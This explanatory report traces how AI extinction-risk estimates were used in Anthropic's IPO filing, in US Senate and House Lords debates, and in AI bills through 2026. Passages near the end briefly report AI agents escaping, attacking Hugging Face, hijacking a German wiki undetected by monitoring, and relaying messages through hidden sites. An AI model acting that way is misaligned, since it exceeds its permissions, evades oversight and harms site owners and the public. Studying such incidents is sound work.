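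### What other AI companies have filed

Musk's SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, is the closest comparison because it owns the chatbot Grok. Its risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Ortutay, and covered Grok's deliberately irreverent modes, such as "Spicy" and "Unhinged". If Mills is right that Anthropic was the first to go so far, SpaceX gave investors no comparable warning about a risk to humanity, even though Musk's p(doom) of 10% to 20% overlaps with Amodei's range. A leader's p(doom) may affect the wording of a prospectus less than the company's reputation does. Anthropic had built its public identity around AI safety, so silence about catastrophe would have looked strange, whereas most people know SpaceX for its rockets.

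When Anthropic published its prospectus, OpenAI had none to compare it with. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, reported that in September Altman had called a stock market listing "ill-advised". In *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), Semafor had wondered how both companies' lawyers would handle the end of civilisation, and tried drafting the risk factors itself. Anthropic's chief executive puts a number on the danger and Altman does not, so an OpenAI filing would be a good test of whether the two companies also describe it differently.

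### The price of speaking about danger

Anthropic also told investors that its views on AI safety could cost it money. It warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The prospectus does not name the Trump administration, but Axios took the warning as a reference to it and reported that Anthropic had no plans to change its behaviour (excerpted in Political Wire, 2026, *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing*).

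If speaking about danger brings retaliation, a listener has more reason to believe the speaker. But companies list remote risks too, so listing this one doesn't prove that retaliation would do much harm. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

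That dispute began because Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government was therefore reacting at least partly to a refusal to do business on its terms, and neither side needed a view on p(doom). Talking about safety also has commercial benefits, and Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising how careful it is. Without knowing how much business Anthropic gains and loses through this reputation, an outsider can't tell whether it would earn more by saying less about safety.

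The risk factor may still affect what people say in future. Before the listing, an employee who posted an alarming probability could embarrass Anthropic. Now the same post could also move its share price and give shareholders' lawyers something to quote. If fewer employees post such numbers, legislators will not be able to tell whether the employees have become less worried or more cautious about what they say in public.

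### The attempts to stop the sale

Soon after Coxon and Hubinger posted their warnings, David Sacks called for the government to investigate Anthropic and suspend its stock market debut, as Perfil's *David Sacks exige investigar a Anthropic y frenar su salida a bolsa* (2026) reported on 10 September. Direct Message News quotes him as saying that the offering "must be paused" until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Sacks had long accused Anthropic of using fears about safety for political advantage, so he presumably didn't share its employees' estimates. But he could use their claims against the company whether or not they were true. If they were true, investors had to know about them, and if they were exaggerated, the company's own staff were spreading false alarm about its product.

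The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought the extinction warning raised a question for the SEC about Anthropic's filing, which was still confidential, and that the answer could stop the deal (Duprey, 2026, *Chamath Palihapitiya*). A prospectus that left out a danger the company's own researchers considered real would invite lawsuits. The words "within our organization" in the published version partly address this problem. Comparing that version with the earlier drafts would show whether Anthropic added the words after Hubinger's post.

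Other opponents were more concerned about savers. Direct Message News reported that, after the filing, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the dangers needed closer examination before they became "intertwined with the public capital markets". Scherer (2026) objected on financial grounds in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, citing nearly $900 billion in spending commitments and unaudited results for 2026.

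The SEC was poorly placed to act on a fear of extinction. It can hold up a share sale if the company's disclosures are false or incomplete, but it doesn't judge whether the product is safe or the shares are a good investment. A company could still sell shares after telling investors it had a 25% chance of ending civilisation, as long as its disclosures were accurate and complete. For the government to act on such a number, it would need to use a different agency or pass a new law.

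The sale went ahead after a delay that predated the warnings. Sources revealed the postponement on 4 September, four days before Hubinger's post, according to Reuters' *Anthropic delays IPO launch* (2026). By early November the main threat to the sale was a fall in AI shares. Koopman (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's $1.5 trillion IPO in doubt as AI sell-off spooks investors* that this might delay the listing or force a dramatic cut in the valuation. The SEC cleared the registration on 18 November, and Anthropic priced the shares above the expected range, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares closed their first day of trading, 19 November, at $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

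CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that the initial $81.3 billion beat the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June. Extra shares brought the total to about $93.5 billion by the time the offering closed on 20 November. The $1.5 trillion valuation was lower than the $2 trillion or more that the press had expected in September, but AI shares had fallen so much that nobody can say whether the extinction warnings accounted for any of the difference.

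Amodei promised at the opening bell to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe and would remain under human control. This was a stronger commitment than Mowshowitz had found in the prospectus, but Amodei made it after the investors in the offering had agreed to buy.

Their purchases are weak evidence of whether they believed the warning, because selling or refusing the shares would not have protected them from extinction. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia and Google, bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the offering. Nvidia's chief executive says that Hinton's 10% has no basis in science, while Google's head of AI signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

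## How legislators used the numbers from 2023 to early September 2026

From 2023 to early September 2026, legislators in Washington and London cited warnings of extinction from AI as expert opinion and quoted them back at the companies as admissions. They asked witnesses whether the danger was real, argued about how much of it a country should accept, and tried to avoid ridicule. Legislators who believed the warnings had to persuade colleagues who mostly knew little about AI, often in a speech of a few minutes.

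### Quoting the companies' own words

AI executives are useful to quote because they profit from the technology they warn about. "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried," Baroness Cass told the House of Lords on 8 January 2026 (Hansard, 2026).

In the same debate, Lord Fairfax of Cameron said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Fairfax overstated the claim, because Amodei's range covers more than extinction. Fairfax wanted the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, stop anyone from building it in Britain and promote an international ban. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such a ban, helped him prepare the speech. Lord Leong, replying for the government, described its testing, investment and training programmes but mentioned neither Amodei's figure nor extinction.

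Senator Blumenthal had tried something similar in May 2023 with Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity, which contained no percentage. In the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant jobs before Altman had to explain himself, and the discussion moved from extinction to employment. Altman predicted that the jobs of the future would be better, and Christina Montgomery of IBM described her company's pledge to train 30 million people by 2030. Only then did Gary Marcus press Altman for his worst fear. A percentage chance of extinction would have been hard to interpret as a remark about employment.

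Senator Dick Durbin couldn't recall large corporations ever pleading with senators to regulate them, and he summed up the AI companies' message as "stop me before I innovate again". But at a hearing in President Trump's second term, Altman said it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a model's release, according to an account quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Altman had changed his mind about the remedy, though not necessarily about the danger. Still, any senator who had believed the companies because they asked for rules now had less reason to believe them.

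### Putting the question to witnesses

On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a closed forum on AI's long-term risks. He opened it by asking every participant for their p(doom), according to people in the room who spoke to Axios (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023). One of them called it "kind of surreal". The answers varied widely, and some participants declined to answer. Schumer confirmed that the subject had come up but wouldn't tell Axios his own number.

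The guest list explains the range of estimates at the forum. The Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Bengio, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a partner at Marc Andreessen's investment firm. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute, and Andreessen puts the risk at zero.

Schumer told reporters that some of the people he expected to be most worried were less alarmed than he had thought, but people outside the room could learn little. In his written opening remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he promised a discussion in "concrete and sober terms" and did not include the question. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he listed four points of agreement, none of which included a number. One was that alignment research is key to reducing existential risk and that the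 government should help it happen quickly, which people who put that risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both accept. Lucas (2023), the Republican chairman of the House science committee, had already complained that October that senators were holding confidential meetings with big technology companies to bypass the normal committee process.

At a House roundtable on 16 April 2026, Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that in the AI race "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," and added that the government should seriously fund research on AI safety. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that another panellist, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall, warned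 about losing the country's competitive edge.

Crane's question is easier to answer than Schumer's, but the answers are less informative. A witness with a p(doom) of 10% could honestly say yes, because we "might be" engineering our destruction, or give Atkinson's answer, because he thinks survival is nine times as likely. Crane could not tell from that answer whether Atkinson put the risk at one in ten or one in a million.

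### Sanders and the authority of Hinton

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, relied on Hinton in particular. In a Senate speech on 8 December 2025, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), he said Hinton had told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than people. On 25 February 2026 he said that Hinton and many other experts had told him there was "a real chance" of humans losing control to AI. He also admitted that he had failed physics in college, so he was openly asking senators to trust the experts as he did.

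Sanders gave no percentage in either speech. His phrase "a real chance" is harder to attack than 10% to 20%, since nobody can ask how he calculated it, but senators had to guess whether it meant 2% or 50%. According to the Congressional Record (2026), he used the February speech to announce a bill to ban new AI data centres, and he spent more of it on job losses than on loss of control over AI. He also talked about children who turn to AI for companionship and data centres that use as much electricity as a million homes. The lack of a percentage made little difference to his proposal, because a senator who put the risk of extinction at zero could still have voted for the ban over these other concerns.

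By the spring, Sanders was using the 10% to 20% figure. At a panel he hosted at the Capitol on 29 April, he asked whether people like Hinton were exaggerating when they gave AI that chance of wiping out humanity. The panel included Max Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Two Chinese scholars, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, joined by video from Beijing.

According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, nobody said yes. Tegmark said Hinton was "sugarcoating it" and that the risk was probably "a lot higher than 20%". Krueger put it above 50% and noted that Hinton's independent estimate is about 50%, to which Sanders replied, "That is very comforting."

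Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reported that all four panellists thought the warnings were not overstated, but only three answered that question. Sanders instead asked Xue whether countries had worked together effectively on AI, and Xue said they hadn't. Zeng agreed with the warnings because, he said, nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe, but he didn't give a number. He later disagreed with Krueger's gloomy forecast, arguing that a superintelligence could also turn out "super altruistic".

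That leaves two new numbers, and both came with a condition. Tegmark was talking about the end of civilisation as we know it "if we steam ahead with completely unregulated AI", and Krueger about what happens if "we don't do anything". Sanders quoted Hinton's range without any condition. Suppose someone puts the risk at 30% if governments do nothing and 5% if they regulate, and thinks the two equally likely. Her overall figure is

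0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%,

which is inside Hinton's range. She could tell Sanders that Hinton was right and also that the risk without regulation was a lot higher than 20%. Tegmark may therefore have disagreed with Hinton less than he seemed to.

Sanders had also chosen people who were likely to agree. He introduced Tegmark as the organiser of the 2023 letter asking for a pause and Krueger as the initiator of the one-sentence statement on extinction. Zeng mentioned that he, Tegmark and Xue had backed a statement against building superintelligence. Yann LeCun would have given a very different answer, as would most of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. The panel was good evidence that serious scientists in both countries are worried, but not that most scientists are.

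Krueger tried to fill that gap by citing surveys that he said showed most AI experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, had told the House of Lords in January that a majority of researchers in a 2022 survey put the chance at 10% or more. Both claims hold only for the version of the AI Impacts question that mentioned humans losing control of AI.

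Sanders exaggerated when he said there had been no serious discussion of the threat in the Senate. Schumer had held a forum on it two and a half years earlier, though behind closed doors.

### The argument about China

The best-known objection to the panel came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wrote on X that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. He objected before Tegmark and Krueger gave their probability estimates, so he wasn't responding to their numbers. Hours before the panel began, Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported that Sanders was dismissing criticism from Bessent and Andreessen for inviting scientists from China. Sanders said that if Trump could sit down with President Xi, scientists could sit down together too.

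Bessent's argument is compatible with Hinton's number. Someone who believed in a 20% chance of extinction could want American standards because she thought they would be the safest. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) described Sanders as breaking with both parties' shared approach of treating AI as a race with China. His audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*, so he was speaking to few opponents.

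Two weeks later, Bessent told CNBC from Beijing that American and Chinese delegations were discussing guardrails for AI. Three days earlier, Sanders had publicly urged both presidents to agree on "AI redlines" (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*), but his statement probably did little to bring about the talks. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that the planned protocol was meant to keep the best models away from criminals and other non-state groups, and that the talks came as Anthropic's Mythos model was exposing serious holes in widely used software. The two governments seem to have worried more about a model that could break into banks than about anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

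### How much risk to accept

Krueger also told Sanders that even a 10% chance of extinction within ten years would be "insane" and a reason to stop. This argument depends on a standard for how much risk is too much. Strasburger had offered one in January, when the Lords debated whether Britain should propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. Strasburger cited estimates of 5% to 20% for an existential catastrophe and said that even 1% would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry (Hansard, 2026).

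Strasburger didn't say over what period, and the comparison depends on it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that a hazardous industry should impose on any member of the public. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year, or 100 times that limit. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or half the limit. But the limit applies to one person's risk of dying, and regulators usually require a lower probability for accidents that could kill many people at once. Strasburger's argument is therefore strong if the worried AI leaders are right, and it still has some force if the superforecasters are.

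Lord Markham, a Conservative, noted that serious people "talk about risks of 10% or so" and called that pretty significant, but he opposed a one-sided moratorium. He thought superintelligence would be much easier to build in secret than nuclear weapons, and he was more afraid of North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first while Britain held back.

The debate was about an international moratorium, so Markham was partly arguing against something nobody had proposed. His better point was that no country could be sure the others were complying. Three weeks earlier, Lord Goldsmith had argued that governments could check compliance, because the most advanced AI needs chips that only a few scarce machines can make, and companies install those chips in enormous data centres. If Goldsmith is right, a treaty might work at almost any p(doom) that would justify one, but if Markham is right, a higher p(doom)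 makes cheating more frightening without making it easier to detect.

Several other peers took a position without citing a number. The Bishop of Hereford supported a moratorium, arguing that intelligence is not wisdom. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a government consultation on the pros and cons of compulsory safety testing. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, did not mention the probabilities. She said that being competitive in AI would keep Britain safest. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) described her answer as a way to dismiss the call. More than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign in January, and Fortune (2026) counted more than 125 by the end of July.

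### Ridicule, and how politicians guard against it

In his December speech, Sanders told the Senate that the investor Peter Thiel had called people who want to regulate AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Sanders quoted the insult against Thiel and asked whether such men thought they had a divine right to rule. Thiel was mocking people for wanting regulation, whatever probability of doom they gave.

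Baroness Bennett, a Green, was sceptical. She told the Lords that there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI, then warned against relying on AI systems that can fail in a power cut or learn from bad data.

Politicians who took the warnings seriously seemed to expect to be dismissed as fanciful or alarmist. "I know this may sound like science fiction," Sanders said in February. Strasburger said that many experts considered his scenarios possible, "not mere science fiction", and Blumenthal had told a Senate hearing that the future was not "science fiction or fantasy", according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. Lord Hunt, who opened the January debate on a moratorium, told the minister that he was no Luddite. In a commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, a former British defence secretary argued for a ban and described the scientists who warn of extinction as "neither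 outsiders nor doom mongers".

A politician who quotes Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's p(doom) of 10% to 20% gets some protection from colleagues who find the idea absurd, because they would have to call Hinton's estimate absurd. A politician who announced his own p(doom) would lack that protection, which may be why Schumer asked everyone else for a number without giving his own.

### Holding companies to their words

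On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. They said it "holds these frontier labs to their words", referring to promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, cites no p(doom), although Sanders had often quoted AI leaders on extinction.

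This was a sensible choice, because a promise to pause is a commitment that a company can break, whereas a p(doom) is, in Searle's terms, an assertion that a critic can only ask the speaker to defend or correct. Sanders (2026) had tried the same approach in a letter of 10 August to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg. He quoted each company's promise, declared that AI had reached the critical threshold and told them to "stand by your words".

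The promises were weaker than he made them sound. Anthropic had dropped its 2023 promise in February, and neither the letter nor the announcement mentions this. OpenAI and Meta had promised to stop at a level of danger they would assess themselves, so they could reply that they hadn't reached it. The bill would solve that problem by giving the decision to the new agency.

The agency would assess what a system can do. The ban would cover AI that surpasses human intelligence, could overthrow governments or has dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Companies that broke it would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. An inspector can test whether a model resists being shut down, but "surpass human intelligence" needs a careful definition. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent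 AI*, the sponsors had not yet released the full text, and on the same day OpenAI's president said the company's new model, Astra, might already qualify as AGI.

Soon afterwards, Senator Ruben Gallego cited Hubinger's probability of "more than ten-percent" in a letter asking for a Senate committee on AI (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*).

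### What laws count in place of a probability

Extinction warnings also came up in arguments over AI laws in Europe and California. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the one-sentence statement on extinction to the European Parliament while urging it to finish the EU's AI Act. Opponents of California's 2024 bill SB 1047 included Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who objected that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable harms such as misinformation and discrimination.

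Neither law contains a p(doom), nor do the two state laws that followed SB 1047, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The table compares them with the Sanders and Casar ban, as announced. It uses the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before the governor negotiated changes.

| Measure | AI it covers | Harm it is meant to prevent | How likely the harm must be |
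| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of over $100 million | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | "Unreasonable risk" |
| SB 53, 2025 | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of over $100 million | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage | "Unreasonable risk" |
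| EU AI Act, 2024 | General-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | No figure; defines risk as probability combined with severity |
| Sanders and Casar ban, announced in 2026 | AI that surpasses human intelligence or has certain dangerous abilities | Loss of human control | No figure in the announcement |

Nobody can derive California's threshold of 50 casualties or New York's of 100 from first principles, just as Hinton can't derive his 10%. But a court can count casualties, and a company's engineers can count the operations they used to train a model. Computing power is still only a rough guide to danger. The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the American ones, and when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he complained that smaller models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered.

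The state laws describe probability with words such as "material" rather than numbers. A 10% chance of disaster surely qualifies, but the laws don't specify whether 0.4% or 0.01% does. This may matter less than it seems, because the laws deal with disasters much smaller than extinction, and smaller disasters are more likely. The median estimate from the mid-2026 expert panel was a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause a disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. A legislator who thinks p(doom) is nonsense can still support a law aimed at these smaller disasters.

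One US law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, requires the government to report experts' estimates of how likely global catastrophes are over the next 30 years, including any that arise from emerging technologies. The law does not set a probability at which the government must act.

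## The warning of 8 September 2026 and the response in Washington

Five days after Sanders and Casar announced their ban, a warning about extinction reached far more people than any senator's had. On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon wrote on X that he was resigning from Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". PBS quoted his prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything". He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but didn't say how likely he thought this was.

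His complaint was more specific than many summaries of it. He thought the companies' safety work was too weak to withstand the pressure to compete, and that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to develop such systems. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explained that he did not call the safety work fake.

Hubinger replied with his figure of more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) dates his post to the same night, while The Next Web dates it to the following day, perhaps because of the time difference between California and Europe. Two other remarks included no probability. Samuel Marks wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years", and Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

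People outside the company also supported the warning. Paul Christiano, who had been head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warned of an irreversible loss of control and said that most people could die. OpenAI announced that he was joining the board of its nonprofit foundation. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down. According to The Next Web, Gary Marcus disagreed, telling Business Insider that cyberattacks and disinformation were serious risks but that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI killed all humans.

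A company can dismiss one departing employee as disgruntled, but that is harder when the head of one of its research teams agrees with him. Anthropic was also an unusual target, since most earlier public criticism of this kind had been aimed at OpenAI (Fortune, 2026).

### The first three days

Congress was in recess, so members responded mostly on X and television. By Friday dozens, mainly Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said Washington needed to wake up. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell". On the talk show *The View* he pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", according to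 *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (Reuters, 2026).

Several members already had a proposal to promote. Sanders said that he and Casar would soon introduce their ban on superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, pushed his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, was more cautious, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and calling for prudent policymaking. Senator Gallego, who quoted Hubinger's figure in his letter, asked for a bipartisan select committee devoted solely to AI.

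The Trump administration was unmoved. On Thursday the president said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. The same day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". He described Coxon's message as a collection of existing fears in one well-written tweet, and thought that the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could limit the harm. Michael was not a neutral judge of Anthropic, and he also told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company.

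House Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a data-centre bill the following week, but gave no sign of wanting broader AI regulation. The House had only four working days left before the November elections. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, complained that Johnson's attitude was "don't care" even though everyone, including the industry, wanted regulation.

Some Democrats were also unconvinced. The top Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who came to the lawmaker with such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. Speakers who give a high probability to get a legislator's attention can therefore lose that legislator's trust.

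This lawmaker nevertheless supported a select committee on AI, because then the member's own staff would not need to learn the subject. Support for such a committee is therefore poor evidence that a legislator fears extinction.

### The following week

The heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September. The next day Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said that lawmakers needed to "act urgently", according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). On Monday AI shares fell worldwide, and Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, linked the fall to the executives' statements rather than to Coxon's.

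Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, Solender (2026) reported on Tuesday in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that consensus remained hard to reach and Trump still opposed regulation.

On Wednesday 16 September, Sanders held a private briefing for senators of both parties. The advance programme gave an hour to Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Nobody seems to have published how many senators came, so it is hard to judge whether the briefing reached anyone who wasn't already worried.

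Hinton's 10% rests on his judgement, whereas Cotra could describe what AI agents had already done. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that the agents behind the July attack had also hijacked a German wiki for two months. No monitoring system caught them, and two outside researchers discovered the hijacking by searching the internet. The week before the briefing, six research groups said that the agents had used at least ten other undisclosed sites to pass messages. A senator can ask for the logs of an incident like this and propose a rule that would have exposed it sooner, without deciding how likely extinction is.

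A coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders on the day of the briefing. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they argued that the summer's AI incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" required a strong response. They described the risks as catastrophic and "plausibly existential" but did not cite a probability. They asked for mandatory safety standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further.

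Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that the chance to act before the elections was by then "essentially shut". On 17 September, Stan (2026), in *Action, not vacation*, reported that 107 House Democrats, about half the caucus, had asked Johnson to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards.

### What became of the bills

Congress had passed none of the main proposals by early December 2026, and none seems to have reached a vote in either chamber. Nearly all predated Coxon's warning.

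| Proposal | Position before 8 September | Furthest known point by early December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune bill | Promised by Klobuchar on 30 July | Draft under negotiation; talks stalled |
| AI Kill Switch Act, Lieu and Moran | Introduced in the House in July | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan | Introduced in the House in July | Introduced |
| Superintelligence ban, Sanders and Casar | Announced on 3 September | Sponsors still promising to introduce it in mid-September |
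| Select committee on AI | No public proposal from Gallego yet | Senators discussing it for the next Congress |

The Senate bill had the best chance because its sponsors included John Thune, the Republican majority leader. According to the Reuters story, negotiators were debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask AI developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

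The sponsors disagreed about how far to go. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that their disagreements had returned by 11 September, three days after Coxon's post. On 29 September Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement and that any committee action would have to wait until after the election. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that this frustrated him. Disagreements with Anthropic also held up the bill.

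The House kill-switch bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down, suspend or shut down an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm. The bill generally covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026) dates the announcement to 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce his own kill-switch bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators did not expect Kennedy's bill, Hawley's bill or Sanders's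 ban to advance.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had spent seven weeks revising a June draft called the Great American AI Act, according to a press release kept by Capitol Releases. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The revised bill overrode fewer, but some critics thought it still overrode too many.

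After the elections, the select committee got more attention than any of the bills. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and Maryland's Chris Van Hollen challenged Chuck Schumer for Senate majority leader. On 19 November, Colorado's Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to both men that the Senate was acting too slowly, and named AI safety as one of three priorities, alongside affordability and accountability. He wanted a plan for regulation on the new leader's first day, suggested a select committee, and asked the party to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human control.

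Van Hollen replied with his own plan, which Giella (2026) reported on 23 November in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. He promised to advance bipartisan legislation, including a requirement for independent evaluation of the leading companies, and to set up a joint congressional committee. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, also argued for a joint committee in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, citing the danger from automated AI research.

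These are plans for 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Hickenlooper thought the Democrats might hold as many as 56 Senate seats, but ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes. Trump can also veto any bill that passes, though a committee can start work without his signature.

### Why this warning spread

Coxon's message was not new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four earlier resignations or mass statements about safety since 2023, several by people more senior than Coxon.

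| Resignation | What the person warned of | Views on X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | 115 million by the next day; later over 150 million |

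Coxon's post had about 19 times as many views as Leike's and over 100 times as many as Sharma's. View counts can include the same person several times.

Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but the sentence he quotes is about a company's priorities and doesn't mention extinction. In a letter quoted in armageddonprose's *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*, Sharma wrote that the world was in peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of connected crises. Coxon was far more direct, saying who believed in the danger, what would happen and by when. Some of the difference in views may come from this directness and some from his colleagues' willingness to back him up.

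Hinton is a better comparison because he too left a leading company and warned of catastrophe, and he gave a probability. He was also much more famous than Coxon. Yet Congress responded to him with far less alarm than it showed in September 2026, so neither a frightening number nor an eminent speaker seems to be enough to produce that reaction.

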